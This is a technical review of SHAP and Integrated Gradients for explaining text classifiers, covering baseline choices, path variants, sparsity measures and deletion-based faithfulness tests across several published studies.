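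Integrated Gradients runs the model on whole sentences of vectors that match no real word. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) measured how far these vectors were from the nearest real word. On short film reviews, the average distance was 0.302 for BERT and 0.669 for RoBERTa. These distances have no natural scale, so they don't show by themselves how much harm the mismatch does.

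*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) gives an example from a model that predicts the next word. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gave most of the credit to the first few tokens and obscured "Columbia", which the researchers judged the most important word. Near the baseline, the gradients were very large and fell roughly exponentially from the first token onwards. Further along the path to the actual input, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. The researchers attribute the early peak to attention sinks, a tendency of such models to direct attention to the first tokens regardless of their content.

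This is a single example. The researchers used norms, so opposite effects within a token could not cancel. Unlike RoBERTa, the model processes text only from left to right. In the paper's wider deletion tests, Integrated Gradients performed best in one of twelve combinations of model and dataset.

Layer normalisation may add to the problem. It rescales a token's vector to a standard size, so a vector at half strength can have nearly the same effect as one at full strength, and much of the change in the output happens in the part of the path near zero. This might also explain why the logit and probability rows for the zero baseline are identical in the BERT table, because the sigmoid has little effect on the ranking if the output barely changes along most of the path.

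*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained with masks and uses its mask embedding as the baseline. The argument is that the model has learned to treat a mask as missing information, whereas models that only predict the next word have no such token. The path therefore starts from an embedding the model was trained on, but the vectors between a mask and a word are still mixtures that it was never trained on.

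### Discretized Integrated Gradients

Sanyal and Ren tried to keep the path close to real words. Their method builds a separate path for each word, starting at the word and working back to the baseline:

1. It looks up the word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary and picks one as an anchor. One version picks the neighbour that needs the smallest correction in the next step, and the other picks the one with the most dimensions already in range.
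2. It corrects every dimension of the anchor that does not lie between the word and the baseline. The corrected vector becomes a point on the path.
3. It repeats the search from the anchor until it has enough points, then connects them to the baseline.
4. It multiplies the gradient at each point by the distance to the next point, and adds up the results.

All the words still change at the same time, so the method doesn't keep the rest of the sentence intact. As "good" moves through its neighbours, "movie" moves through its own, and the combination can mean something quite different from the original.

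With padding as the baseline, the method did better than Integrated Gradients and three other gradient-based methods in eight of nine combinations of model and film-review dataset. Readers also ranked its highlights above those of Integrated Gradients. Searching for good anchors seems to matter less than expected. On long reviews classified by DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, anchors picked at random from the whole vocabulary produced about 90% of the improvement over Integrated Gradients.

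The choice of baseline matters more. Enguehard compared Discretized Integrated Gradients with plain Integrated Gradients on the same nine combinations. When the baseline was padding, hiding the top tokens from the discretized method lowered the probability more in all nine. The result reversed in all nine when the baseline was the mask token. The original result may only show that a path near real words makes up for a poor baseline, so it doesn't establish that such a path is better in general.

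The irregular path also makes the sum less accurate, and adding points changes the path instead of refining it. Sanyal and Ren reported an average completeness gap of 3.7% for DistilBERT on short reviews, after inserting points halfway between existing ones. Sinha Roy and Kundu, who also inserted such points, found a median gap of 33% for the same type of model and dataset, and 110% for BERT on long reviews. The papers don't explain the discrepancy.

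Sinha Roy and Kundu's version of Integrated Gradients spaces its points evenly along the straight line, moves each to a nearby word and uses the mask token as its baseline. It beat plain Integrated Gradients on most measures, but their figures for plain Integrated Gradients on short reviews match those that Sanyal and Ren got with padding. In all six combinations that Enguehard also tested, plain Integrated Gradients with the mask token produced a larger drop in probability than Sinha Roy and Kundu's method. The experiments were separate and sometimes used different samples, but they give little reason to prefer the more complicated path.

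### Sequential Integrated Gradients

Enguehard's own method changes one word at a time. To score "damn" in "Do your damn job!", it keeps the other words fixed, replaces "damn" with the mask embedding, moves that embedding in a straight line to the real one, and adds up the gradients for "damn". It then does the same for every other word and rescales the scores.

Each word's score before rescaling satisfies its own version of completeness:

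$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x)=F(x)-F(\bar{x}^{\,i})$$

Here *x̄*<sup>i</sup> is the text with only word *i* masked, and the sum runs over the word's embedding dimensions. The right-hand side is the change in score when that word is masked. So, apart from integration error, the method ranks words exactly as masking them one at a time would. Enguehard needed about five days to explain 2,000 long reviews with the method on BERT, whereas masking takes one run of the model per word, plus one for the full text, and no gradients.

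The method measures each word only with all the other words present. For "not good", it gives "good" −1 and "not" −2. These add up to −3, although the score with both words present is only 1 lower than with both masked, because each word gets the whole interaction instead of half. If a comment contains two insults and either is enough for the highest score, both get 0, because removing just one doesn't change the score. SHAP avoids this by also testing each insult without the other.

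With the mask baseline, Enguehard's Sequential Integrated Gradients produced a larger drop in probability than Integrated Gradients in seven of nine combinations. The test resembles the method's definition, since both measure what happens when words are removed from an otherwise complete text. Aghababaei and colleagues found a smaller benefit with a zero baseline in 2025. In their tests, the sequential method did better only on texts of up to ten tokens, and only on one of two deletion tests. It took 4.66 seconds per short text, compared with 0.45 for Integrated Gradients.

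### What a comparison should report

To separate the effect of the method from the effect of its settings, a comparison of SHAP and Integrated Gradients needs to state:

- which SHAP explainer it used, and with how many evaluations
- what replaced hidden words, and whether neighbouring masks were merged
- the baseline for Integrated Gradients, and the model's score on it
- whether each method explained the logit or the probability
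- the number of integration steps and the remaining completeness gap
- whether token scores are sums or norms over the embedding dimensions
- how it treated special tokens and word pieces
- whether it removed or rescaled any scores before measuring their spread

A comparison is fairest when both methods start from the same baseline. SHAP can replace each hidden token with one mask token, and Integrated Gradients can start from mask embeddings in the same positions, with the special tokens fixed in both. If both then explain the logit, their scores must add up to the same total, apart from integration error. Readers can check this by adding up the published scores. If the totals clearly differ, the two methods were explaining different changes in the classifier's output.

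## What have side-by-side runs on real classifiers found?

Side-by-side runs on real text classifiers have given conflicting results on whether SHAP or Integrated Gradients is sparser, and few of them measured sparsity. The toxic-comment study's claim that one method is sparser is based on written descriptions of selected examples, not on a measurement.

### The toxic-comment study

Dhara and Sheth used Civil Comments, a public collection of reader comments from 50 news sites. They counted a comment as toxic if its toxicity score in the dataset was at least 0.5. They trained RoBERTa-base with one pass through 20,000 comments and tested it on 4,000 others.

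| | Classifier says harmless | Classifier says toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comment | 3,566 | 118 |
| Toxic comment | 120 | 196 |

Labeling every comment harmless would have given 92% accuracy, only two points below the classifier's. The classifier's F1 score for the toxic class is 0.62. It labeled 3,762 comments correctly. Dhara and Sheth give the total as 3,566, which counts only the harmless comments, but this error doesn't affect the explanations.

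They then ran both methods on comments the classifier had correctly flagged, wrongly flagged or missed, choosing confident predictions over borderline ones. They report that SHAP gave high scores to a few open insults and emotional words in correctly flagged comments. In wrongly flagged ones, it sometimes highlighted a single negative or political word, as in a sarcastic comment about "Lady" Hillary looking down on "us poor, deplorable masses".

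If the classifier flagged the comment because of "deplorable", an attribution that puts most of the credit on that word is correct, and it is useful to a moderator who wants to know what went wrong. Dhara and Sheth treat this as a weakness of SHAP. They also write that SHAP can misclassify such a comment, but SHAP doesn't classify anything.

They describe the Integrated Gradients attributions as more distributed. They print scores only for the top eight tokens in one harmless comment, which the classifier rated harmless with a probability of 0.997. "Away" scores highest at 0.221, followed by "war" at 0.195 and "to" at 0.165. The other five, "firms", "suspect", "position", "http" and "Energy", range from 0.105 down to 0.066.

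They conclude that Integrated Gradients covers more of the context, but its explanations are harder to read because no token clearly stands out, while SHAP is clearer but may lose context.

### How much the examples can support

Dhara and Sheth say the eight scores show that Integrated Gradients is more sensitive to long-range dependencies in long comments and in implicitly toxic ones. But the comment is not toxic, and the scores don't show that the effect of "away" depends on "war" or any other token.

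This comment has no SHAP scores, and the two SHAP plots are for other comments, so readers can't compare the methods on the same text. They also can't tell how widely credit is spread across the comment. The top three scores make up 56% of the total for the eight listed tokens, but their share could be much smaller once the other tokens are counted. The eight scores add up to 1.043, and two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so either some of the other tokens have negative scores or the scores aren't on a probability scale.

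A further table summarises credit as distributed in correctly flagged comments, concentrated on one word in wrongly flagged ones, and weak and diffuse in missed ones. Credit spans many words in long comments and few in short ones. The table is captioned as a comparison of both methods, but its rows aren't labelled by method. The row on long comments must be about Integrated Gradients, since it includes a claimed advantage over SHAP. If the whole table is about Integrated Gradients, that method also concentrates credit on single words in false positives, contrary to the general description. If the rows are about different methods, the contrast between them could come from the comments rather than the methods.

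Dhara and Sheth also don't report most of the settings that affect sparsity, including the baseline and number of steps for Integrated Gradients and what replaced hidden words in SHAP, and they don't say how many comments they examined. Their preference for confident predictions could also have affected the result, because confident predictions of toxicity probably include many comments in which one strong word determines the prediction. In the threshold example, that was enough to make SHAP the sparser method.

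They call the evaluation qualitative and list the lack of quantitative tests among its limitations. The patterns they saw may well be real, since people looking through attribution plots would probably notice a large difference in spread. They also expect the patterns to hold in larger samples and other toxicity datasets, but the study didn't test that.

### Measures that would test the claim

Any measure of spread starts by turning the scores into shares of the total absolute score:

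$$p_i=\frac{|A_i|}{\sum_j |A_j|}$$

*A*<sub>i</sub> is the attribution of token *i*. One common measure is the entropy of the shares:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Entropy (*H*) is 0 if one token has all the credit, and it rises as the credit spreads. It is easier to read as *e*<sup>H</sup>, the effective number of tokens. If five tokens share the credit equally and the others get nothing, *e*<sup>H</sup> is 5.

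The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, works in the other direction. *H-Sets* (2026), on image classifiers, and Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, both use this formula:

$$G=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{n}p_{(k)}\,\frac{n-k+0.5}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p*<sub>(k)</sub> are the shares, sorted from smallest to largest. An even split gives 0, and sparser attributions give higher values. The simplest measure to explain is the smallest number of tokens that together receive at least 80% of the credit.

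In a sparse attribution for a ten-token comment, two tokens might have shares of 0.60 and 0.24 and the other eight 0.02 each. In a distributed one, the shares might be 0.18, 0.14, 0.14, 0.12, 0.10, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.04.

| Measure | Sparse example | Distributed example |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.27 | 2.20 |
| Effective number of tokens | 3.6 | 9.0 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.68 | 0.25 |
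| Tokens holding 80% | 2 | 7 |

All the measures agree here, but they don't always. In a 100-token text, one attribution might give half the credit to a single word and divide the rest equally among the other 99, while another gives ten words 10% each. The first has the more dominant top word, but it takes 61 tokens to reach 80% of the credit, compared with 8 for the second. People looking at a plot of the first would probably call it sparse because of the spike. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) found a similar conflict on images. Maps with a few extremely large values and a noisy background scored well on the Gini coefficient, while maps with a quiet background and no such peaks scored well on entropy.

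The Gini coefficient also depends on the length of the text. Adding ten tokens with scores of 0 to the distributed example raises its Gini coefficient from 0.25 to 0.62, although the original ten tokens still share the credit in the same way. The entropy and the 80% count don't change. Any of these measures can fairly compare two methods on the same text, but comparing the average Gini coefficient for long comments with the average for short ones is not very informative.

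Some studies calculate the shares or the spread differently, with large effects. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), which studies features inside language models, passes the scores through a softmax before calculating entropy, so each share is proportional to *e* raised to the score. This removes most of the differences between scores well below 1. For example, scores of 0.60 and 0.02 become 1.82 and 1.02. The sparse example would then have an effective number of 9.8 tokens out of 10.

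Dhaini and colleagues also measure the share of tokens whose absolute score is at least 0.1. In the sparse example, two of the ten tokens meet this cutoff. If the same attribution were in logits and added up to 10, all ten would meet it, since the smallest score would be 0.2. A fixed cutoff therefore works only if both methods' scores are on the same scale.

None of these measures depends on where in a comment the credit falls, so randomly shuffling the scores among the tokens would leave them all unchanged. Checking whether Integrated Gradients covers a broader stretch of a long comment would also require a measure of position, such as the distance between the first and last of the tokens that hold 80% of the credit.

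### Counting peaks

The best evidence for the claimed direction comes from Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*. They studied how many tokens an explanation should highlight. They set this number, *k*, separately for each attribution, whereas most studies use a fixed *k*, such as the top five. To find *k*, they counted peaks, which are tokens that score higher than both their neighbours and above the average for the text.

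Their classifier was DistilBERT, trained on e-SNLI to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They trained it ten times from different random starting points and used the version whose attributions were most typical. On the test set of nearly 10,000 pairs, SHAP's Partition explainer had an average of 4.5 peaks per pair, compared with 7.3 for Integrated Gradients.

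The support for the claim is less clear at other cutoffs. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) tried several cutoffs and ran Integrated Gradients both with and without multiplying the gradients by the input embeddings. The multiplied version appears to be the one that matches the formula for Integrated Gradients, which multiplies the average gradient by the distance from the baseline. The 7.3 peaks come from the version without this multiplication.

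| Peaks must exceed | Partition SHAP | Integrated Gradients, multiplied | Integrated Gradients, not multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean of all scores | 4.54 | 5.68 | 7.30 |
| That mean plus one standard deviation | 2.16 | 2.27 | 2.66 |
| That mean plus two standard deviations | 1.25 | 1.02 | 0.64 |
| The mean of the positive scores | 3.34 | 3.83 | 3.47 |

Negative scores explain much of the original gap because they pull the mean down, so even small positive bumps count as peaks. When Kamp and colleagues took the mean of the positive scores only, SHAP's gap with the unmultiplied version shrank from 2.8 peaks to 0.1, and its gap with the multiplied version shrank from 1.1 to 0.5.

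In the row for two standard deviations, SHAP has more of these very high peaks, which fits the idea that it more often gives one token far more credit than the rest. Unmultiplied Integrated Gradients averaged 0.64 such peaks per text, so at least 36% of the texts had none. Overall, the table tends to support the claim, but the difference is modest for the version of Integrated Gradients that matches the formula.

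The number of peaks is also only a rough measure of how widely credit is spread. Credit spread over five neighbouring words produces one peak, while two small bumps in an otherwise flat attribution count as two. Each word's share of the total would be more informative and could be calculated from the same scores. The task also differs from toxicity detection. A classifier usually needs words from both sentences to decide whether one contradicts the other, so a single word is rarely enough.

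### Kinds of word

The "lexical" part of the claim is that SHAP favours words that are informative on their own. Kamp and colleagues provide a partial test of this by counting stop words (such as "the" and "of"), punctuation and the main parts of speech among each method's top four tokens.

SHAP's selections were close to those of human readers, while those of unmultiplied Integrated Gradients were different. But the usual, multiplied version didn't differ significantly from SHAP on any of the three counts, so there is no good evidence that the two methods credit different kinds of word on this classifier. Significance tests can miss small differences, and e-SNLI contains few insults, so one method could still give more credit than the other to swear words in toxic comments.

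About 10% of the top four tokens were punctuation marks under both versions of Integrated Gradients. Kamp and colleagues suggest that the method may find roughly where in a sentence the important information is, but miss the exact word. Chance could also largely explain the result. The texts average 24.4 tokens and normally contain two full stops, so about 8% of tokens picked at random would be full stops. The result therefore gives little reason to believe that Integrated Gradients favors punctuation or uses it as a marker of position.

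They also counted how many phrases the top four tokens fell into, which comes closer to measuring how scattered the highlights are. The average was 3.5 phrases for SHAP, 3.5 for multiplied Integrated Gradients and 3.7 for the unmultiplied version, compared with 3.3 for people who marked important words in the same texts. By this count, the two methods' top tokens are about equally scattered, though the count ignores all other tokens.

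### Results in the other direction

*EvalxNLP* (2025) introduces a software framework for comparing explanation methods and tries it on a film-review classifier built on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. Over the full dataset, Integrated Gradients did best on the complexity measures, so its attributions were simpler than SHAP's, the reverse of what Dhara and Sheth describe.

The length of the film reviews may explain the result. If the comparison used the Partition explainer with a low limit on model evaluations, SHAP would look less sparse on long reviews than it really is. But the classifier or the baseline for Integrated Gradients could explain the result just as well.

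Kancharla (*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, 2026) also reached the opposite conclusion, using the same kind of evidence as Dhara and Sheth. He trained DistilBERT to label short sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Integrated Gradients consistently picked out opinion words, such as "wonderful" and "engaging" in one positive review. SHAP also found relevant words, but its scores often looked noisy and changed from run to run.

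Kancharla's setup could plausibly have produced noise. He used a form of Kernel SHAP, which can give noisy scores when the sample is too small, and he had to reshape the inputs to fit the classifier. He did not measure spread. His study and the toxic-comment study, both from 2026, rely on readings of selected plots and describe the two methods in nearly opposite ways. At least one description must depend on the classifier, the texts or the settings.

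A larger study by Dhaini and colleagues measured spread using Gini coefficients for six attribution methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on five language models. They wanted to know whether explanations are equally good for texts about men and women, so their tables give the gaps between the sexes. The coefficients for each method appear only in box plots, which don't establish which method is sparser overall.

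Their results do show how easily the spread of credit changes. One of their datasets, GECO, pairs sentences that are identical except for words such as "he" and "she". Across all methods and models, the Gini coefficients for the male and female versions differed significantly in 70% of the runs on GECO. If changing a pronoun can shift the spread, differences between a few selected comments are weak evidence of how the methods behave.

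### Disagreement about the top words

Most comparisons look at which tokens rank highest, not at how much of the credit those tokens receive. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work, and 21 of them had seen explanations of the same prediction disagree. They cared about the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the sizes of the scores were not directly comparable between methods.

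Krishna and colleagues therefore built six measures of agreement that ignore the sizes of the scores. Four compare two methods' lists of top *k* features. One counts the features that appear in both lists, and the other three count those that also match in rank, in sign, or in both. The remaining two measures compare how the methods order any chosen set of features. The team applied them to a classifier that sorts news articles by topic, with *k* set to 11, a quarter of the average text length. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top tokens had the same rank in both lists. Kernel SHAP's rank correlations with the other methods were about 0.2 to 0.4, while LIME's were 0.4 to 0.6. Kernel SHAP and LIME used large samples, so sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement.

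We can't infer anything about sparsity from this result. Two attributions that rank every token in the same order, with the same signs, would agree perfectly on all six measures, even if one were sparse and the other distributed, as in the examples above. Two equally sparse attributions can also have no top words in common.

Agreement also depends on how many words are compared. In the 2023 experiment by Kamp and colleagues, SHAP and LIME agreed best, especially on the first few tokens. Pairs that included unmultiplied Integrated Gradients agreed much less, but they agreed more as the lists grew longer. That increase is partly automatic, because two lists that contain the whole text must agree.

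Methods disagree partly because they credit different words in the same phrase. In the 2024 experiment, average agreement between methods rose from 0.61 to 0.69 when Kamp and colleagues compared phrases instead of tokens. On their scale, 0.5 means no overlap and 1 means identical lists. Larger units make chance agreement more likely, but it rose only from 0.54 to 0.57. In two-word phrases such as "the ships", plain gradients nearly always selected the noun, while gradients multiplied by the input selected "the" about half the time, so a token-level comparison can count a disagreement even when both methods select the same phrase.

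Retraining a classifier can change which words the same method ranks highest. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of their final layers. It compared the quarter of tokens ranked highest for each classifier, using texts that both classifiers labelled the same way. For RoBERTa on short film reviews, the two lists from Integrated Gradients shared about 54% of their tokens, while those from Kernel SHAP shared about 79%. SHAP was more stable in most, but not all, of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

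The study used norms to combine scores across the embedding dimensions, so summed scores might behave differently. A comparison like Dhara and Sheth's, which used one trained classifier, can't separate a lasting difference between the methods from one that arose by chance in training. That would take several separately trained copies of the classifier.

Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between methods is informative only when they share a value function (the rule for scoring partly hidden texts), baseline, path and way of altering the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't fully meet this condition because their paths differ by definition. If they used the same logit and mask baseline, the path would be the main remaining difference.

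The 196 toxic comments that the classifier caught would be enough for a first test. One could run both methods on each comment, first on logits and then on probabilities, and count the tokens that hold 80% of the credit each time. If SHAP is sparser only on probabilities, the sigmoid is the likely cause. If it is also sparser on logits, the classifier must be combining words in a way that the two methods treat differently.

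## Whose scores better predict what the classifier does?

When researchers hide the words each method ranks highest, SHAP tends to predict the classifier's reaction slightly better than Integrated Gradients. But few studies have run both on the same text classifier, and SHAP also gets its scores by hiding words.

### Removing the top words, or keeping only them

The two standard tests follow definitions from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for explanations of text models. Both start from *r*, the tokens that an explanation ranks highest. Comprehensiveness is how far the classifier's probability falls when *r* disappears from the text. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only *r* remains:

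$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(r)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the probability of the predicted class for the full text. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score means that the top tokens are nearly sufficient for the prediction.

Suppose a classifier's logit for "toxic" is −3 when every word in the comment "Resign, you useless clown" is masked, and that "clown" adds 4, "useless" adds 2, and the other words add nothing.

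| Visible words | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| all four | 3 | 0.95 |
| all except "clown" | −1 | 0.27 |
| only "clown" | 1 | 0.73 |

If an explanation ranks "clown" first and *r* is that one word, comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.27 = 0.68 and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.73 = 0.22. An explanation that ranks "useless" first has a comprehensiveness of 0.22 and a sufficiency of 0.68, which is worse on both tests. Studies usually repeat the tests for several sizes of *r* and average the results. Aghababaei and colleagues point out that comprehensiveness naturally rises as more words are removed, so two methods are comparable only if the same fraction of the text is removed for each.

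In this form, the tests use only the order of the scores to check whether the top words matter more than the others. They can't show whether credit should be concentrated, as in SHAP, or spread out, as in Integrated Gradients.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests can also give a correct explanation a low score. If a comment contains two insults and either is enough for the highest classifier score, removing only the top-ranked one changes nothing, so comprehensiveness for a single word is 0. If "moron" is written as "more on", removing "more" destroys the insult, but keeping only "more" doesn't preserve it, so an explanation that ranks "more" first passes the comprehensiveness test but fails the sufficiency test.

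### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* tested SHAP on BERT classifiers for film reviews and news topics, using the mask token to hide words. The table gives comprehensiveness first and sufficiency second:

| Ranking | Short reviews | Long reviews | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070, 0.279 | 0.039, 0.302 | 0.020, 0.296 |
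| Grad-SAM | 0.152, 0.191 | 0.115, 0.229 | 0.086, 0.201 |
| Attention to the marker token × gradient | 0.227, 0.153 | 0.236, 0.208 | 0.144, 0.170 |
| SHAP | 0.219, 0.149 | 0.178, 0.179 | 0.163, 0.160 |

SHAP clearly beats Grad-SAM, which multiplies the model's attention weights by their gradients. But neither gradient method in the table is Integrated Gradients, which the study didn't run. On long reviews, SHAP also had much lower comprehensiveness than the method in the third row, which uses only the attention from BERT's marker token to each word. So the results give no reason to think that gradients in general are a poor guide to the effect of removing words.

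The values look low partly because of the formula. The study removes 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens but divides the total of the three results by five, so comprehensiveness can't exceed 0.6. It also ranks tokens by absolute score, so a word that counts strongly against the predicted class can be included in *r*, and removing it raises the probability instead of lowering it. On reviews of at most 15 tokens, the researchers could also calculate exact Shapley values, which scored 0.215 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.216 for SHAP's estimates. Estimation error therefore probably makes little difference on texts that short.

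A direct comparison comes from El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*. They trained LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case involves. They explained 200 cases with both methods and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. Sufficiency was almost the same:

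| Tokens kept | SHAP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.129 | 0.128 |
| 5% | 0.128 | 0.126 |
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.124 |

The differences are well within the variation between seeds, which was about 0.01. I wouldn't read much into the tie, however.

 

Each case could be up to 512 tokens long, but Kernel SHAP had only 128 masked versions of it, so the regression had far more unknowns than data points. Keeping 50 tokens also barely improved on keeping five, which suggests that the test is barely sensitive to which words remain. Scoring a random ranking the same way would show whether either method did better than chance.

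El Kacemi and colleagues then retrained the classifier with an extra penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. Sufficiency got worse for both methods. With 10% of the tokens kept, it was 0.257 for Integrated Gradients and 0.180 for SHAP. The Integrated Gradients result varied a lot between seeds (standard deviation 0.081). Keeping 10% of the tokens also took the prediction further from the original than keeping 1% did, although more text should normally bring it closer. The classifier may react unpredictably to a few dozen words among hundreds of masks.

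*DeepFaith* (2025) ranked methods on ten faithfulness measures, using film reviews and news articles. Its classifiers were LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text one token at a time, and Transformers, the family that includes BERT. A lower average rank is better:

| Classifier | Kernel SHAP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, film reviews | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| LSTM, news | 6.4 | 4.9 |
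| Transformer, film reviews | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Transformer, news | 3.9 | 5.9 |

Two results cast doubt on the rankings. Kernel SHAP used only ten samples per text, far too few for a film review, so its scores must have been close to guesswork. Yet it ranked ahead of Integrated Gradients on both Transformers, though only barely on film reviews. Also, two of the other methods, occlusion and feature ablation, both hide one piece of the input at a time and should give nearly the same scores with the settings listed, but their average ranks on the news Transformer were 2.7 and 8.5.

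Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, avoids deletion tests altogether. He objects that they create unnatural inputs, that a network can make up for a missing word by using others, and that nobody knows the right answer against which to check the test. He instead compares each method's top words with words that people marked as reasons, which measures plausibility. The scores below are F1 scores for BERT classifiers:

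| Task | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short reviews | 0.330 | 0.287 | 0.258 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.330 | 0.342 | 0.387 |
| Hate speech | 0.276 | 0.345 | 0.293 |

Only the difference on hate speech is clearly larger than the margins of error. SHAP did worse than random there, but it may still be faithful, because a faithful method should disagree with people if the classifier relies on words they consider irrelevant. Kancharla's test of faithfulness has the same problem, since it depends on whether the highlighted tokens could plausibly have influenced the prediction.

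### Earlier results, with four properties measured together

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Input Feature Attribution Analysis*, ran Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients on BERT and on BART, a model that pairs a text reader with a text generator. One dataset, SNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, and the other, FEVER, asks whether evidence supports a claim. They measured four properties:

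- Faithfulness, by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but counting how often the predicted label changes instead of how far the probability falls.
- Agreement with people, by how well the ranking recovers the tokens that annotators marked.
- Simulatability, by how much the explanations help a second model to predict the first model's answers.
- Complexity, by the entropy of the scores, which is higher when credit is more spread out.

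Shapley values did better than Integrated Gradients on comprehensiveness overall, while sufficiency showed no clear pattern. Both methods beat a random choice of tokens on comprehensiveness. Results for the other properties were:

| Classifier | Agreement with people, % (Shapley, Integrated Gradients, random) | Gain in simulation, F1 points (Shapley, Integrated Gradients) | Entropy (Shapley, Integrated Gradients) |
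|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 75.5, 70.7, 76.3 | 2.7, 1.3 | 2.08, 1.91 |
| BERT, FEVER | 58.1, 61.1, 63.1 | 3.9, 1.7 | 2.76, 2.57 |
| BART, SNLI | 65.7, 70.4, 73.3 | 8.3, 5.9 | 1.86, 1.94 |
| BART, FEVER | 59.4, 57.6, 60.9 | 6.7, 0.7 | 2.82, 3.19 |

Measured by entropy, Integrated Gradients was sparser than SHAP on BERT but less sparse on BART, with both datasets. For BERT on SNLI, the effective number of tokens sharing the credit was about 6.8 with Integrated Gradients and 8.0 with SHAP. For BART on FEVER, it was about 24 with Integrated Gradients and 17 with SHAP, and Integrated Gradients spread its credit slightly more evenly than random numbers would. Sun and colleagues calculated entropy over an equal number of top tokens for each method, not over the whole text, so these numbers understate the full spread. Even so, the sparser method changed with the classifier, which a general rule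 about the two methods can't explain.

Concentration didn't go along with faithfulness either. On BERT, Integrated Gradients was sparser but less comprehensive.

Shapley values helped the second model more in all four rows, and in seven of eight cases when the researchers also tried another way of inserting the explanations into the text. This is the most consistent advantage in the study, but some caution is needed because the second model saw explanations during the test as well as in training. Each explanation depends on the first model's prediction, so the second model could have learned to read the answer from the pattern of highlights without learning how the first model works.

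Ballestero Ribó's master's thesis, *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients* (2025), covers a task closer to comment moderation. He trained BERT to detect hate speech on HateXplain, a collection of social media posts in which annotators marked the words behind their judgements. SHAP's Partition explainer scored 0.13 on comprehensiveness and Integrated Gradients scored 0.10. On his version of sufficiency, where higher is better, they scored 0.73 and 0.70.

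Ballestero Ribó calculated these scores slightly differently from usual. He first rescaled each attribution so that its absolute scores added up to 1. He then compared words against a range of importance thresholds, instead of removing a fixed number of them, and took the area under the resulting curve. The result therefore depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Suppose that removing one insult lowers the probability by 0.9 and that no other word matters. If an attribution gives the insult a share of 0.8, the insult counts as important at every threshold up to 0.8, and the area is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If another attribution also ranks the insult first but gives it a share of only 0.3, the area is 0.27. SHAP's small lead could therefore come from more concentrated scores rather than a better ranking of the words.

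The thesis also found SHAP slightly closer to the annotators' marks than Integrated Gradients, by 0.77 to 0.75. Mihaila found the reverse with the same dataset and type of model. The two studies used different measures and trained their own classifiers, and each tested only one trained model per task, so a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 in the thesis isn't a good reason to choose one method over the other.

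### Why deletion tests suit SHAP

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency compare the classifier's score on the full text with its scores on masked versions, and SHAP also calculates its values from the scores of masked versions. If the metrics and SHAP hide words in the same way, every score used in the metrics is also one of the scores that define the Shapley values. Integrated Gradients uses the classifier's gradients at points between the masked and full text, which the metrics don't measure.

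A made-up classifier with two tokens shows how this can decide the result:

$$F(x_1,x_2)=x_1+2x_2+4x_1^3x_2$$

The score is 0 with both tokens masked, 1 with only the first visible, 2 with only the second visible, and 7 with both visible. SHAP splits the interaction of 4 equally, so the tokens get 3 and 4. Integrated Gradients splits it 3 to 1, in proportion to the exponents, so they get 4 and 3.

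| Method | Top token | Drop when it is removed | Drop when only it remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | second | 6 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | first | 5 | 6 |

SHAP does better on both tests. Integrated Gradients correctly reflects that the first token enters the interaction three times, but that has no effect on what happens when someone removes a word.

Whether this makes the tests unfair depends on what the user wants to know. They are more useful to a moderator deciding which word to delete than to a researcher studying the network's internal calculation. A win for SHAP is also less impressive than it looks, because other methods match particular tests even more closely. If *r* is a single word, comprehensiveness measures the effect of masking that word, so no ranking can beat masking each word in turn and choosing the one with the largest effect.

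Masking one word at a time loses its advantage when several words are removed at once. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compared it with LIME, Kernel SHAP and another variant of SHAP on pairs of sentences. Comprehensiveness, measured in log-odds, was 4.14 for masking one word at a time and between 4.71 and 4.93 for the other three methods, which use many combinations of words. A word may matter only after another is removed, and masking words one at a time cannot reveal that.

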